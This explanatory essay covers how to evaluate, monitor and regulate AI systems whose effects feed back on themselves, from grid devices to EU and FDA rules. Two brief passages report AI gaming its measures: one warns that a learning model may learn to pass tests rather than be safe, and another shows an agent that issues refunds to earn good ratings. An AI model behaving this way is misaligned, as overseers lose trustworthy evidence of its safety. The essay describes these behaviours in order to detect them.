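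Suppose company A reports 30 crashes over 3 million miles and company B reports 10 over 500,000 miles. B has fewer crashes in total but twice as many per mile. Even the per-mile comparison would be unfair if B drove in a crowded city centre and A in quiet suburbs. The federal crash reports do not include mileage, may contain unverified information and sometimes record the same crash more than once.

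Better data can solve part of the problem. Lin and colleagues describe an analysis that compared the crash rate of Waymo's self-driving taxis over 7.14 million miles with estimates for human drivers. The comparison still depended on matching the roads and conditions, and severe crashes are so rare that comparing their rates can take hundreds of millions of miles. The operator also tends to have the most complete data and an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues do not think this rules out studies by operators, but they want outsiders to be able to examine the definitions and methods.

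Logs also have gaps wherever the system's own decisions determine what gets recorded, as in lending and policing. Collecting more logs of the same kind would not fill these gaps.

Lin and colleagues recommend deciding before deployment what claim the data should support, then recording the data that claim requires. A city that wants to know whether a navigation app slows other drivers needs travel times for people who don't use it. If nobody measures those times before the app spreads, the city can't recover them later.

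### Audits that continue after launch

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, propose treating an audit as a continuing statistical estimate of whether a system is breaking a stated limit. For example, a benefits office might require that its system get no more than 5 percent of claims wrong. If an independent check of 200 random claims finds 12 errors, the estimated error rate is 6 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 9 percent. If the check covers 4,000 random claims and finds 240 errors, the range narrows to 5.3 to 6.7 percent, and the office can be fairly sure the system is over the limit.

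Frequent checks lead to more false alarms. If each weekly check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there will be two or three a year on average even if nothing is wrong. The true outcome may also arrive late, as when a borrower defaults three years into a loan.

Auditors also have to agree on what the limit means. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than other defendants. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups. Each side used a different definition of fairness, so more monitoring could not have settled the dispute.

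Many slow effects never appear in a system's logs. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a 2026 conference, proposes a six-stage evaluation that starts by asking the people affected what they want to know. In its example, a school worries that teachers and pupils will rely too much on a chatbot. The evaluators identify observable signs of over-reliance, such as whether teachers still check the chatbot's material. They then collect evidence in realistic use, analyse it, report to the school and keep monitoring.

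This approach could detect a change in habits that accuracy scores would not measure. But if teachers checked less material after a year, the school would not know whether the chatbot or a heavier workload was responsible. Comparing classes with and without the chatbot would help separate the two. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that many individual teams may be unable to sustain such evaluations, and suggest sharing methods and tools.

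When a system learns during use, evaluators need a way to tell when its last evaluation is out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests keeping detailed logs of what the model has learned and limiting how far it may drift from the tested version, with automatic re-evaluation if it exceeds those limits. It also warns that the model may learn from constant testing how to pass the tests rather than how to be safe. A possible alternative is to check whether the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, are still intact, but the tools for tracking these mechanisms while a model learns are not yet mature. A drift limit would miss feedback that occurs through changes in a model's surroundings while the model itself stays fixed.

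### The case for testing once

A one-shot test is cheap, and a developer can repeat it under the same conditions. If version 12 of a routing model scores worse than version 11 on the same recorded trips, the change in the model must be the cause. In a trial on real roads, rain could also explain the lower score. A test on recorded data also exposes nobody to harm. If a model sends cars the wrong way down a one-way street, the developer can find out before any real driver follows the route, and cancel the launch.

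Developers can also test far more versions with a fixed set of tests than with long trials. Cursor's schedule of a new checkpoint every five hours would produce about 1,750 versions in a year. A company could not run a three-month trial of each, but it could run the fixed tests on all of them and use longer trials to study the effects of the updating process as a whole.

Better one-shot tests can catch some feedback problems before launch. Engineers used a test with two cars to calculate that a long line of them would be unstable. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) propose *behavioural tests* for AI agents, which examine how an agent gets its results. One customer-service agent might solve a customer's problem while another immediately gives a refund, and both might earn the same satisfaction rating. But the refunds could encourage more customers to complain. A tester could tell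 the agents apart by varying the difficulty of the complaints and checking whether the response changes. An agent that offers a refund every time probably isn't trying to solve the problem.

Cherep and colleagues want to keep ordinary performance tests too, and Lin and colleagues consider benchmarks essential for measuring progress under controlled conditions. These tests are risky when used to choose between systems whose effects depend on how people respond. A lender can use old loan records to reject a model that confuses monthly income with annual income, but not to determine which model will do best once borrowers respond to new interest rates.

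## Engineering limits and legal duties for systems that stay in operation

An operator can weaken a feedback loop without fully understanding it, because engineers can interrupt it at several points between a reading and the action that follows. There are fewer ways to intervene through law, which mostly requires the maker of a single product to foresee, monitor and correct what that product does.

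### Limits on size and speed

The simplest measure is to limit what a controller may do. In one of the cooling trials, Luo and colleagues let the program set the chillers, the machines that cool the water, only to temperatures between 40 and 52°F (about 4 to 11°C). This was part of a set of 59 constraints on its actions. Such limits hold even when the program's predictions are wrong.

The program still saved energy at both sites, but getting the limits right took a lot of work. The building managers had never had to write down their rules so exactly, and some rules conflicted, which occasionally left the program with no permitted action. The rules also barred the program from some useful steps that the old controller took. The researchers had to find and relax these rules one by one.

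Limiting how much each device can change its power use can stop swings in demand from growing without ending them. With 2.2 million water heaters that respond to price, each swing was 10 percent larger than the last. If no heater may change its use by more than 0.5 kilowatts, the group can move demand by at most 1.1 gigawatts. Once the swings reach that limit, demand keeps alternating between 1.1 gigawatts too high and 1.1 gigawatts too low.

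Slowing the heaters' response can remove the swings. If each heater moves only halfway towards its target at each step, a brief excess of 1 GW leads to a cut of 0.55 GW, followed by a rise of less than 0.03 GW and almost nothing after that. However, if a power station fails, the heaters provide only half as much relief in the first step.

Luo and colleagues also allowed the chillers to switch on or off only once every two hours. Switching one off safely required predicting whether the others could meet the cooling demand for that long, but the controller's model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The researchers therefore used hand-written rules to set how many chillers ran, so the program could not learn to improve that decision. They could not tell how much this or any other single measure helped, because the trials were short and conditions kept changing.

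### Devices that should not act together

These limits do not stop a million devices from acting at the same moment. In the simulation by Nardelli and Kühnlenz, fridges that all reacted to the same low voltage made the voltage swing up and down. Making each fridge react only with a certain probability, or after a random wait, could prevent the swings. Random waits turn one large jump into many small steps, and if a fridge checks the voltage again after waiting, the other fridges' reactions may already have corrected it. The method works only if the designer chooses suitable probabilities or waiting times.

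Random delays are a disadvantage in an emergency. If fridges each wait a random time of up to ten minutes, only one in twenty will have responded after 30 seconds. That may be fast enough for an hourly price change, but a grid that has just lost a power station needs a response within seconds.

*Frequency Regulation with Thermostatically Controlled Loads* (Kasis and Lestas, 2020) replaces the random wait with a different frequency threshold for each device. A fridge switches off immediately when the grid's frequency falls below the fridge's threshold, unless it is already close to its maximum temperature. Fridges switch on in the same way when the frequency is too high. Because the thresholds differ, the number of fridges that switch grows with the size of the disturbance.

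Different thresholds are not enough by themselves, so Kasis and Lestas add a cap that in effect keeps the gain below 1. The fridges that respond to any given frequency deviation must be too few to cause a deviation of that size themselves. Suppose a 1 GW change in load can shift the frequency by at most 0.1 hertz. The fridges with thresholds of up to 0.05 hertz must then draw less than 0.5 GW in total. Even if they all switched together, they would shift the frequency by less than 0.05 hertz, too little to set them all off again.

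Kasis and Lestas prove that with a very large number of devices, there will be periods of any chosen length in which the frequency stays as close to normal as desired. The proof does not establish how soon such a period begins. They also simulated the grid of north-eastern North America with 2.5 GW of fridges and a sudden 1 GW increase in other demand. The frequency deviated less with thresholds than with randomised switching, and the fridges did not synchronise. Randomised fridges did better when they reacted ten times as strongly, but a stronger reaction can make them switch more often.

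The cap also prevents some fridges from responding to small deviations that they could help correct. Setting it requires knowing how strongly the grid reacts to a change in load. The cap applies to all devices together, so if two manufacturers each sell enough fridges to reach it, the total is twice the limit, even though each company's calculation is correct.

### Local checks and fallbacks

Another measure is to add a check before a system acts on a signal. Nardelli and Kühnlenz simulated washing machines that start when electricity is cheap, which can cause a surge in demand when the price drops. When each machine had to check its local voltage before following the price, the voltage fell much less under the same prices. However, owners may wait longer for clean clothes or miss the cheap period altogether.

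Voltage is also a shared signal, so machines that check it at the same instant may all measure a normal voltage and start together. The check therefore probably works best when combined with random waits. The simulation used a very simple direct-current circuit, so it supports the idea but can't predict how large the benefit would be on a real street.

A controller needs a fallback for when other measures fail. In the cooling trials, the building's existing controller took over automatically if the program broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action. Staff could also switch the program off by hand. Since the old controller ran the plant every other day during the trials, the operators knew it worked. A fallback that has stood idle for three years is much less certain to work, especially if it depends on people who no longer practise the task. To keep a fallback ready, operators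 have to maintain two systems.

A fallback that protects one site can also cause trouble elsewhere, as when the Virginia data centres switched to backup power together and the grid suddenly lost their demand. Testing the backup at a single site would not have revealed this.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act places most of its duties on *providers*, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name. The strictest duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 15(4), providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must design them to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take measures to deal with any such "feedback loops" that occur.

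This fits a hiring model that keeps learning from the people it selected, but it fits a frozen model poorly, because a frozen model can be part of a feedback loop without learning anything. It also barely addresses systems whose outputs are unbiased but cause problems when too many people follow them.

Two other duties continue after release. Under *post-market monitoring*, a provider must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. This is the closest the Act comes to a duty about networks, but a provider rarely has its competitors' data. A system must also undergo a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Learning that stays within limits the provider set out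 in advance is not a substantial modification.

The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 with an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law's stated reason is the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Summaries by two law firms, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, agree on the main new dates.

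| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Monitoring and incident reporting for high-risk AI in certain regulated products |
| 2 September 2027 | The European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and essential services |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI built into regulated products |
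| 2 August 2030 | Compliance for systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The first date comes from a policy tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*. The Omnibus delays both the rules that decide which systems are high-risk and the requirements those systems must meet, including Article 15(4). Some providers may therefore have to start monitoring compliance on that date, even though the requirements do not yet apply and the guidance on how to monitor is not due for another year.

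Older systems get a longer exemption. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. During the exemption, adoption could rise from 1 to 80 percent of a market. As in simulated Rome, that increase alone could reverse the system's effect, but the exemption would still apply because the design had not changed.

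The Omnibus also narrows the definition of *safety component*, which helps determine whether AI in road traffic or electricity supply is high-risk. Systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience no longer qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A program that charges one car when electricity is cheap would probably fall outside the definition, since its failure endangers nobody. If a million such programs failed at once, they might endanger people, but the test seems to apply to one system at a time.

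One new provision explicitly mentions feedback. It allows companies to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". A speech-recognition company could use it to check whether minority speakers were getting worse results and no longer using the system. For systems that are not high-risk, the provision permits such checks but does not require them.

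### Update plans for medical models in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Repeating this for every retrained model would be slow. A 2022 law therefore lets a maker submit a *predetermined change control plan* for approval in advance. The FDA's guidance, finalised for AI devices in December 2024, asks for three things:

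- a description of the specific changes the maker plans
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests a new version must pass and the way it will reach users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls those risks

The maker can then release updates that follow the plan without a new submission. Other significant changes still need the usual review, and the maker can't use the plan to give the device a new medical purpose. The EU's exception for learning within limits set in advance is similar.

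Such a plan can allow harm that its tests don't detect. Suppose a maker promises that each new version of a survival model will have at least as high an AUC on recent records as the previous version. In the radiotherapy example, AUC rose because patients who had lost an effective treatment died as predicted. The maker could follow its plan exactly and release a model that continued the harm. A better plan would require the maker to record whose treatment the model changed, or to compare outcomes with those of patients treated without it. Even then, a plan for one device would not cover a second company's model that changed the same patients' care.

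### One product or the whole network

In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that rules like the AI Act treat risk as a property of a system, although harm often comes from interactions between systems, companies and users. Companies also adapt to the rules and may split a system into parts to stay below a threshold, much as smaller data centres would fall outside NERC's draft rules. Paz wants regulators to map these interactions, simulate a rule before adopting it and revise it as people respond.

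The petrol stations support the first part of this argument, because each station's software could comply with every rule about software while margins rose across the market. But Paz offers reasoning rather than data, and he goes too far in claiming that no refinement of risk-based regulation could work. The cap on fridges is a fixed numerical limit designed to prevent a network effect, and an engineer can check it in advance, although somebody has to add up all the fridges.

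Some sectors already have a body with a view of the whole system. Grid operators measure total load, and NERC asked them in its alert to study what happens if many sites disconnect at once. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends building on such bodies by having the US standards institute work with the energy department and the federal energy regulator on shared standards for testing AI in grid operations. The EU has also moved towards sector rules. The Omnibus largely removes AI in machinery from the AI Act, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements, including monitoring, to the machinery law by August 2028.

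There is a strong argument for relying on sector regulators, because they know the equipment and can often see the total effect. But they can be slow. NERC was four years into its investigation when the Virginia event happened, and its binding standards were still unfinished. Regulators' authority may also not cover the cause of a problem, as Leonia found with its street closures. CSIS's proposals focus on tools that grid companies use, but the water heaters and washing machines in the simulations belonged to customers.

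The EU does have one law that requires assessment of a whole service, the Digital Services Act. Under it, the largest online platforms, including Google Maps, must assess the systemic risks they create. The Official Journal of the European Union names these assessments as the starting point for supervising AI built into such platforms. But the risks listed in the Act concern matters such as illegal content, fundamental rights and elections, so congestion on a side street would be hard to classify as one of them.

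Nobody can yet measure compliance with Article 15(4), because it does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Evidence from related duties is discouraging. Few FDA-registered AI health tools come with a monitoring plan, and grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for large computing sites. Experience with AI in grid control rooms is also limited. An international survey cited by CSIS found that 23 percent of grid operators used AI in daily operations such as load forecasting, while 70 percent used it for planning and managing equipment.

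Product rules and network rules could be combined. A product rule could require every fridge manufacturer to build in an adjustable frequency threshold, and the grid operator could assign the thresholds so that the total stayed under the cap. The operator would have to revise them as people bought more fridges or the grid changed, so manufacturers would also need a secure way to update fridges already in use.
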